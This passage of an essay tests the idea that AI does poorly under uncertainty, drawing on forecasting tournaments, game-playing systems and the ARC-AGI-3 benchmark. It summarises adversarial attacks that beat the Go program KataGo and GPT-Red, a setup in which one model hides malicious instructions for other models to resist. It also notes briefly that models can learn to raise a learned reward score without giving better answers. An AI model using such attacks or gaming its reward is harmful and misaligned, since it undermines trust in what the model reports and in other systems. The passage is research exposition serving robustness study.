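Investors face a similar problem when they decide how to divide their money. The standard mathematical approach, mean-variance optimization, looks for the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk. It requires estimating each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. That means 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. An investor who puts an equal share into each asset doesn't need to estimate anything.

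In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 optimizing models with dividing money equally among the assets, using seven sets of market data. Equal division did not always win, but no model was consistently better on three measures: return relative to risk, the riskless return an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading required. Errors in the models' estimates more than canceled their gains from better diversification. Gelmini (2024) replicated the study and found that changing the length of the data window was not enough to beat equal division systematically.

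In simulations based on the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that optimization would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. No real market would keep the same statistical properties for that long, so an investor can't solve the problem by waiting for more data.

Google Flu Trends had plenty of data for estimating the spread of flu from internet searches. Gigerenzer writes that Google analyzed some 50 million search terms to build it. Google trained the first version, which used 45 variables, on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu broke out unexpectedly in the summer of 2009, the program underestimated its spread. Google responded with a more complex version that used 160 variables, and shut the program down in 2015 after two further updates.

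*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the program with a recency heuristic, which uses only last week's share of doctor visits that were for flu and predicts the same share for this week. The heuristic was more accurate over the period studied, March 2007 to August 2015. In a graph in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, its predictions are almost impossible to tell apart from the actual figures.

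The flu result is the clearest of these cases where a complex model failed because the world changed, but the two methods also had different information. The heuristic used the previous week's figure from doctors, while Google's program relied mainly on searches. A complex model that also had that figure could have copied the heuristic and then tried to improve on it, for instance by allowing for the season.

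### What the principle implies for AI

The stable-world principle has three conditions: a well-defined situation, stability and a lot of data. Data were scarce in the city and portfolio studies, and the world changed in the flu study. But all three studies concerned a well-defined problem, because a researcher had specified what to predict and how to score the predictions. They are good evidence that complex methods can lose when data are scarce or conditions change, but they don't show what happens when nobody can list the possible outcomes. They also compared complex methods with simple rules, so they do not test Gigerenzer's claim about human intelligence.

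If the whole principle is true, AI should do best at tasks with fixed rules and unlimited practice. It should do much worse at predicting a particular war or election, and skilled people should beat it, because few past cases are comparable and the causes may be new.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and people learn in situations similar to those where they will apply the lessons. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading, or the later situations are different. One of Hogarth's examples was a physician famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

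A chess program that learns by self-play has an extremely kind environment, but kind environments are not the same as small worlds. The physician's feedback misled him even though his question had only two possible answers. Weather forecasters study an atmosphere that nobody can describe completely, yet they find out the next day whether it rained. People can also make an environment kinder by writing down their predictions and checking them later.

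### Is complexity the problem?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, questioned whether simple rules succeed because they ignore information. They studied Bayesian versions of regression, in which a prior represents what the model assumes before it receives any data. With a weak prior, these models behave like ordinary regression. They proved that the models turn into tallying or take-the-best as the prior becomes infinitely strong. In their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best, so giving some information less weight worked better than ignoring it.

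The manager's problem with the new shop shows why. Suppose she gives weight *w* to the chain's figure and 1 − *w* to the shop's own average. The bias of the mixture is *w* times the bias of the chain's figure, so its expected error is

*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 12/*n*

This is lowest when *w* = 12/(*n* + 12).

| Days of data | Error of the chain's figure | Error of the shop's own average | Best weight on the chain's figure | Error of the best mixture |
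|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

The mixture beats both simpler methods at every sample size. But to find the best weight, the manager has to know roughly how far off the chain's figure is likely to be, which she can't estimate well from only a few days of data. The weight may also become wrong if the shop's sales change. A simple rule can still be the better choice in these conditions, because it requires fewer estimates that she could get wrong.

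Language models also make it harder to say when data are scarce. Few past elections closely resemble the next one, but a model has been trained on text about thousands of elections and many other subjects, and this background can serve as a good prior. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. In one, players draw cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs, and the decks with the larger immediate rewards lose money in the long run. All five models did significantly better than people at this task, and four came close to the best known strategies. One model did worse than people at another task, in which players bet at stated odds. These tasks are small worlds that psychologists have written about for decades, although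 the study changed their wording and payoffs. The experiment shows that a very complex model can sometimes learn quickly from few observations, which we would not expect from a simple reading of the bias-variance trade-off.

The word "complex" is ambiguous too. Google Flu Trends had one way of making predictions and could not switch to last week's figure when searches became misleading. A language model has far more parameters, but it can use a simple rule when one is appropriate. The forecasting platform Metaculus even includes one in the standard prompt for its own AI forecasters, telling them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is close to the recency heuristic. One could defend the stable-world principle by counting a model as simple whenever it follows a simple rule. But then the principle would give no reason to expect large AI models to do badly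 in unstable situations, because their performance would depend on whether they can choose the right rule.

### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting tournaments test the claim about human intelligence more directly, because people and AI systems predict the same real events. Metaculus has run tournaments for bots, AI systems that search for news and then estimate probabilities. In the one that began in January 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer.

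*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each tournament. Zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
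| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments, but in the summer of 2026 it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.935). The best individual people may still be slightly ahead, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring. The result also depends on picking good bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the smaller team the organizers selected.

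Results from an open tournament are similar. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not match the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from statistical series such as share prices. The others are market questions, taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. When the benchmark began in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In April 2026 they still led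 the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

By July 2026 that lead had disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions. In the overall ranking, this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

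Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The AI systems and the people have therefore answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. The tournament results point to the same conclusion.

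A second objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's own probability estimate for every market question, from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that anyone who simply submitted this estimate would score 70.93, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent earns 50. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own baseline models averaged 68.1 with the market's estimate and only 51.5 without it.

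So most AI systems would have done better to copy the market's estimate, much as Google would have done better to repeat last week's flu figure. This supports Gigerenzer's view that a simple rule can beat a complex method in an uncertain world. But a market price summarizes what many traders have found out, so the rule is simple only for the person who copies it. The superforecasters also saw the market's estimates, and their lead over the copying rule no longer held after Dominus's correction either, so the comparison doesn't favor human judgment over AI.

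Until the middle of 2025, the tournament results fitted the stable-world principle well, since machines dominated games while people were better at predicting politics and business. A year later, the best AI systems had roughly caught up at forecasting. The world had not become more stable or better defined, so the bots' earlier deficit was not due to a permanent limit on what complex systems can do under uncertainty. This greatly weakens the claim that people have a special advantage under uncertainty, at least for questions like those in the tournaments. The earlier studies still support the narrower claim that complex methods lose their edge over simple rules when data are scarce or conditions change.

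Forecasting tournament questions lie between small worlds and ill-defined situations. Someone else has already noticed that an event matters, listed the possible answers, and set a date and a rule for deciding which is right. The forecaster still has to work out which facts are relevant, and nobody can list those in advance. Many of the questions are also nearly settled by the time anyone answers them. Dominus found that the market's estimate was within five percentage points of 0% or 100% for about half of ForecastBench's market questions.

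A government choosing a policy needs to forecast what would happen under each option, which in Savage's terms means finding the consequence of every act. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought AI was gradually improving at such questions but still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of a choice. If voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already failing, an opposition victory will predict a bad economy even though it doesn't cause it.

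Researchers can rarely check causal forecasts about the real world, because they never observe what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on as many times as they like. They can measure a decision's effect this way because Freeciv is a small world.

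## Systems trained on one game, and what happens when the game changes

The strongest game-playing programs learned through unlimited replay, which Freeciv also offers researchers. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. It trained a separate network for each game by playing against itself, and became superhuman at all three. Researchers have since given systems like this unusual opponents, altered levels and new rules to test what they learn.

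### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses these numbers to guide a tree search. It follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not examined, gets the network's estimates for that position, and adds the new estimate of winning to the average for each move along the line. Then it starts again from the current position. At every step it follows the move with the highest score:

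Q + *c* × P × √N / (1 + *n*)

Q is the average estimate so far of the move's chance of winning, P is the network's probability for the move, and *n* is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of trials of all moves in the position, and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that look promising but that the search has seldom tried. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 16 trials in a position with three legal moves.

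| Move | P | *n* | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

A has the best average, but the search tries C next because it has barely examined C. If the network's estimate for the new position is only 0.15, C's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.57, so the search goes back to A.

After several hundred trials the program makes a move, usually the one it has tried most. Suppose 70 percent of the trials went to move A, 20 percent to B and 10 percent to C. The network had assigned them 50, 30 and 20 percent, and training shifts its figures toward the search's because the search looked further ahead. After the game, training also shifts the network's estimates of winning toward the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better targets for the network.

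This loop depends on conditions that the game already provides. Because the rules are exact, the search can look many moves ahead without getting the board position wrong. The program can play millions of games, and losing one does no harm. Every game ends in a result that nobody disputes. Self-play adds an opponent of suitable strength at every stage of training.

### Intractable but well defined

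Self-play is much older than AlphaZero. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) describes how Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned partly from games against itself, though it only reached amateur level. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, depended much more on human knowledge. Its opening book drew on more than 700,000 grandmaster games, and its programmers worked with a team of grandmasters to tune an 8,000-term formula for judging positions. It usually searched six to eight moves ahead, and it looked up the answer once only a few pieces remained.

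AlphaZero did without the human chess knowledge, and other systems have done without some of what AlphaZero had.

| System | What it did without | What it still had |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess, Go, shogi) | Human games and advice | Exact rules, unlimited practice, a clear result |
| MuZero (the same games and Atari) | Rules to use in its search | Unlimited practice in the real game, a clear score |
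| Libratus (poker) | A view of the opponent's cards | Exact rules, unlimited simulated hands, a count of the money won |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | A view of the whole map, a short list of moves | The game itself to practice in, a clear result, many recorded human games |

MuZero seems the closest to a system for large worlds, because it learned its own model of how a game responds to each move. But the game it learned from always followed the same rules and could be restarted at will. All of these systems learned to play well in games too large to search exhaustively, without having to work out what would count as winning.

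Superhuman play can also be far from perfect. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on two games that have exact solvers. In Connect Four, their program chose a best move 78.5 percent of the time but made at least one mistake in each of 60 games. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. On a 10-by-11 bar, the program agreed with the solver on only 47 percent of the moves the solver could judge.

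When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the program played 60 games on that bar without a mistake. The network could therefore play that well, but it had not learned to through self-play. Kong and colleagues trained their own programs and did not test DeepMind's, so we can't infer from these figures how often AlphaZero goes wrong at chess.

### A strange opponent

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass.

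The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules that Go programs use. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness.

In this cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo could save the ring at many points, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

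Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. On their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers call the strategy simple enough for an amateur to copy. People have also used it against several other leading Go programs, so KataGo is not the only one with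 this weakness.

The rules of Go stayed the same in these experiments, and every position in the attack was legal. But such positions rarely came up in the games KataGo played against itself, so they were out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. A win rate is an average over the positions that usually occur, so it can be irrelevant against an opponent who steers the game toward rare ones. A fixed set of possible positions therefore doesn't guarantee that a system has learned to handle them all.

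*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of self-play games from cyclic positions. The second was to train an attacker and a defender alternately for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the vulnerability. The researchers then trained new attackers against each program.

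| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| The transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. More search also helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, the attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits won only 27 percent at 65,536. But most of the new attacks were variants of the old one. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on that summary that two of the separately named attacks still relied on a cyclic group. Human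 players find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, which suggests that KataGo learned to recognize particular examples and not the general idea.

Since the transformer program was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. They expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications, since it is hard to achieve even in Go, a well-defined game that KataGo plays far better than any person.

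The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the attackers could practice against KataGo without limit while KataGo could not learn from its losses. A human champion who kept losing in the same way would probably notice. The experiments show how a fixed system can fail, which is relevant to any AI system that developers release and do not update, but they leave open how a system that learns during use would perform.

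The weakness is probably not confined to one game, although the evidence from other games is thinner. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used an automated search to find situations where a leading agent for a football video game did badly, some involving offsides. In Go, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still mentions such attacks as an imperfection of programs trained like AlphaZero. It adds that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

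### The same game with a different layout

AI agents have outscored people on all the standard Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of trained agents on altered versions of these games. Most changes made a game easier or left its difficulty about the same, so if an agent scored lower on an easier version, added difficulty could not be the reason.

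Agents trained on Pong can go wrong by relying on the opponent's paddle. The computer-controlled opponent moves it up and down to follow the ball, so its position reveals roughly where the ball is, and earlier research had found that agents use this shortcut. In one altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which makes the game no harder for a person but removes the agents' cue.

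The researchers compared agents with people on 15 games, with one altered version of each. Even IMPALA, the most adaptable of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on ten of the altered games. The 128 people practiced a game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played the altered version for 15 more. Their scores on the altered versions were higher for 13 games, slightly lower for one and clearly lower for Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze.

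*HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the altered games, reports that agents trained on them mastered the changes. The problem was therefore in what agents had learned from the original games. Agents that first convert the picture into a list of objects and then apply decision trees coped better, with an overall performance loss of about 20 percent.

These results probably overstate how fragile the agents were. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 versions partly because most agents did worse on them, so we can't use ten out of 15 to estimate how often a small change causes trouble. IMPALA's average score on a wider set of changes was still above that of human experts. Unlike the agents, people could also keep learning while they played the altered version. The study does show that a superhuman score can depend on a coincidence in the game that has little to do with the skill we assume the score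 measures.

Varied training reduces this risk. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. With few training levels, the agents did much better on levels they had seen than on new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Larger networks also did better on new levels.

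Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in the Atari games. Most agents became good at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

Procgen measures near transfer, or how well skill carries over to a very similar task, because the same program generates the training and test levels. It shows that an agent can learn to handle whatever varies during its training. A designer who wants an agent to cope with different mazes can train it on thousands of generated mazes, but the designer has to know beforehand that the mazes will change.

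### When the rules change

Developers of commercial video games regularly publish updates that change the rules, which creates natural experiments. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent called SpireZero through two updates to Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game. Players make several hundred decisions per game about which cards to collect, which route to take and how to fight. SpireZero learned only from its own games, without search, and the fully trained agents won 73 percent of games at the highest difficulty.

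The design is unusually good for finding causes. A single number, the seed, fixes all the chance events in a game, so the researchers could play the same game under the old and new rules. They could also reverse one change at a time.

The first update changed 57 cards, 69 other items and 35 monsters while the agents were still in training. Each of the game's characters had its own agent, and the worst affected agent's win rate fell by 10 percentage points. A single card caused almost all of that loss, and restoring its old rule brought back all ten points. The agents recovered after three to five more hours of training under the new rules, and could still play the old version as well as before.

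The second update mostly affected one character, whose win rate dropped from 55 to 21 percent. This time the drop was spread across 40 cards, none of which accounted for more than a few points. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of the 34 points, no faster than it had first learned the character. The researchers had read the list of changes before running any games and correctly predicted which character would suffer. People who know what a system relies on can therefore sometimes predict which changes will hurt it, if they can see the list of changes beforehand.

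At SpireZero's usual speed, 300 million decisions take between 10 and 28 hours. A person making one decision every five seconds, without a break, would need more than 47 years. Retraining is therefore practical when someone can supply the new rules as a simulation that runs thousands of times faster than real life, but a company whose market has changed cannot go through the new conditions millions of times.

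SpireZero was also slow to discover that an option had improved, since an agent that learns only from what it tries gets no evidence about options it has given up. The first update made one card useful only in combination with others, and the agent soon stopped taking it. When the researchers restored the card's old rule, the agent turned it down all 156 times the game offered it. With further training, the agent needed 400 to 500 million decisions to get back to taking the card half as often as it once had, though the rate had originally fallen by half in about 35 million.

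A similar problem kept the agent from finding strategies that combine several cards, since the first card brings no benefit until the agent has the others. AlphaDefect, an independent program with a different design, neglected the same kinds of cards, although strong human players often take them. When Wang, Guo and colleagues forced an agent to take a family of related cards in half of its training games, it also began to choose them in the other half. The agent could learn the combinations but had not found them through its own exploration.

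*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) made more drastic changes to two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two-player poker. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in that round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers pitted 30 strategies against one another under the normal payoffs and under 20 altered sets of payoffs.

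Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 made no difference because it didn't change the players' incentives. When cooperating with a defector earned the highest payoff, the more cooperative strategies moved ahead. Over the 20 changes, 28 of the 30 strategies had a statistically significant shift in their scores.

Poker was less sensitive to rule changes. The researchers tested ten strategies under five new rules, including one that reordered the hand rankings so that a high card could beat a full house. The most disruptive rule, which made players exchange hands before the showdown, changed the average player's share of the money by only about nine percentage points. A player that acted at random had the best average score under the new rules. Changing the value of the cards doesn't hurt a strategy that ignores them, so a small drop in performance is not in itself a sign of competence.

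People wrote all of these strategies by hand, and none of the strategies could learn, so the study is evidence about which kinds of rule change matter, not about how a superhuman system would respond. *CATArena* (2025) comes a little closer by testing AI agents that write game-playing programs. It reports that the less capable agents failed to produce valid or robust strategies for a version of chess with a different starting position and different moves.

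### What carried over from games

AlphaZero's training method transfers to new rules much better than the programs it produces, because researchers can run it again with the new rules. DeepMind researchers did this in 2020 to explore alternative rules for chess, training a new network for each version. Outside games, researchers first had to find substitutes for the rules and the score, and those in each field used a different part of the method.

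Protein research borrowed the least from the game programs. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, learned from a large public collection of structures that laboratories had already worked out, without self-play or AlphaZero's tree search. Like the game programs, it used a deep neural network and a lot of computing power, and it had a clear score because researchers can compare a predicted structure with a measured one.

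The influence of game-playing systems is more direct in mathematics. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, treats proving a theorem as a game in which each move is a step in the proof. A neural network suggests steps, a tree search explores them, and a program called Lean checks whether they are valid. The network then learns from the proofs that succeed. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics. Because Lean provides exact rules and an indisputable result, the method works much as it does in chess. But someone must first state the theorem precisely, and deciding which theorems are worth proving is a different kind of problem.

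Developers of language models adopted the practice of learning from results. To train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, they had a model attempt large numbers of math and programming problems. A program checked the answers or ran the code, and training made the successful kinds of attempts more likely. Ordinary conversation has no such check, so developers have instead trained a second network to predict which answers people prefer and used its predictions as the score. This extends the method to tasks with no agreed winner, but a model may learn to raise the score without giving better answers.

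Self-play is also used to make language models more secure. In *GPT-Red* (2026), one model learns to hide malicious instructions in material that other models read, and those models learn to resist the instructions. The defenders became steadily more robust to attacks the researchers had kept out of training, which is better evidence of robustness than success against familiar attacks. KataGo's defenses failed a harder test, in which researchers trained a new attacker against the finished program.

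## Tests on games the system has never seen

AlphaZero and programs like it play millions of practice games before anyone measures how good they are. In a large world there is often no chance to practice, so it would be more useful to know how a system does in its first hour with something unfamiliar. Researchers now test this with games that AI systems are unlikely to have seen in training.

### Skill and the speed of learning

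The AI researcher François Chollet made the case for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enough practice, so skill at one task is poor evidence of how the system would cope with another. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

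value of the skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the test situations differ from those the system learned from. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the information it took in while learning. If two systems become equally good at a task, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice counts as more intelligent.

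A program can play a game very well and still learn it inefficiently. A hobbyist's program for the card game Slay the Spire won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting after training on about 13.8 million games, according to 8e9f in *Amber Eye*. The best human players win an estimated 85 percent, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. But a person who played eight games a day for 50 years would play only about 146,000 games.

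The idea of testing a system on many games is older. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined the intelligence of an agent π as its total success over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate K in general. As a practical substitute, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) suggested in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* writing games in a formal language, drawing a sample of them and averaging the agent's results within a time limit. Togelius later helped run a competition in which programs played video games that the organizers kept hidden. In its main track, the programs received a simulator, so they could try out moves before making them.

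### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests based on his proposal. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few colored grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third, a set of 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and an AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

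The developers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and any resemblance to existing games. Players should need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist when they move and that some things act with a purpose. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. In later levels, players combine what they learned in earlier ones.

Anyone can play 25 of the games, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practice on the public ones should help less. The foundation took this precaution because it believes AI companies' models had absorbed its earlier puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used their numbering for colors, which nobody had given it.

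The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's claim that people can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and a typical person would probably not finish all 135.

The scoring rewards players who need few actions. If the median person who completed a level took *h* actions and the AI took *a*, the AI's score for that level is

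(*h*/*a*)²

with the ratio capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count more. In a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an AI that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score about 6.7 percent.

This is only part of Chollet's measure. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score ignores how much computing a model does between moves. It also doesn't subtract anything for the vast amount of text and practice the model was trained on, some of which would count as priors in Chollet's formula. The developers tried to solve this by making such knowledge useless, but they could not entirely succeed, because a model trained on thousands of other games and puzzles may have learned how to work out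 rules.

### From below 1 percent to 100

The table shows the best scores and two intermediate scores. The July and November figures and their dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not state the test conditions. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls the model's input, memory and available actions.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
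| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Not stated |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Not stated |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

GPT-6's score in the same list is 99.95 percent, which matches the Provider Adapter run, so the 100 percent for GPT-6.2 is probably an adapter score too.

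In the spring, models could often identify what a single action did but failed to work out how the game worked. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of the two models, both of which scored below 1 percent. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking the targets and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring, then guessed that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

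Success on a small task can hide a mistake. Opus passed its first level for the wrong reason, as the Pong agents did when they relied on the opponent's paddle, and only a harder level exposed the mistake.

By September the best model no longer had this trouble. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra worked out the rules of a game and wrote them down in its own compact shorthand, along with the positions of objects and its planned moves. In a run that scored 98.6 percent with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is a fairly demanding standard. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

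The ability is still far from universal. In October and November, several smaller or cheaper models scored below 6 percent. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small got 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Its score on the static puzzles was a poor predictor of its score on the interactive games, even though one organization designed both tests to measure the same thing.

### What the harness gap means

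With the standard harness, Astra carries nothing from one move to the next except any notes it wrote in its reply. The adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. The underlying model is the same in both setups.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
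| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned, but without it, Astra did much better when it reasoned more, perhaps because it had to reconstruct its thinking before each move. On games that Astra solved under both conditions, the runs with the adapter used about half as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

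So the missing 37 points were mostly due to memory. Astra could work out the rules, but it often didn't write down enough of what it knew. A person would have a similar handicap if they forgot everything after each move except what was on a notepad. None of the 486 people had to play that way, so the adapter score is the fairer comparison with people. The standard score is more relevant to jobs so long that a model has to work from its own notes.

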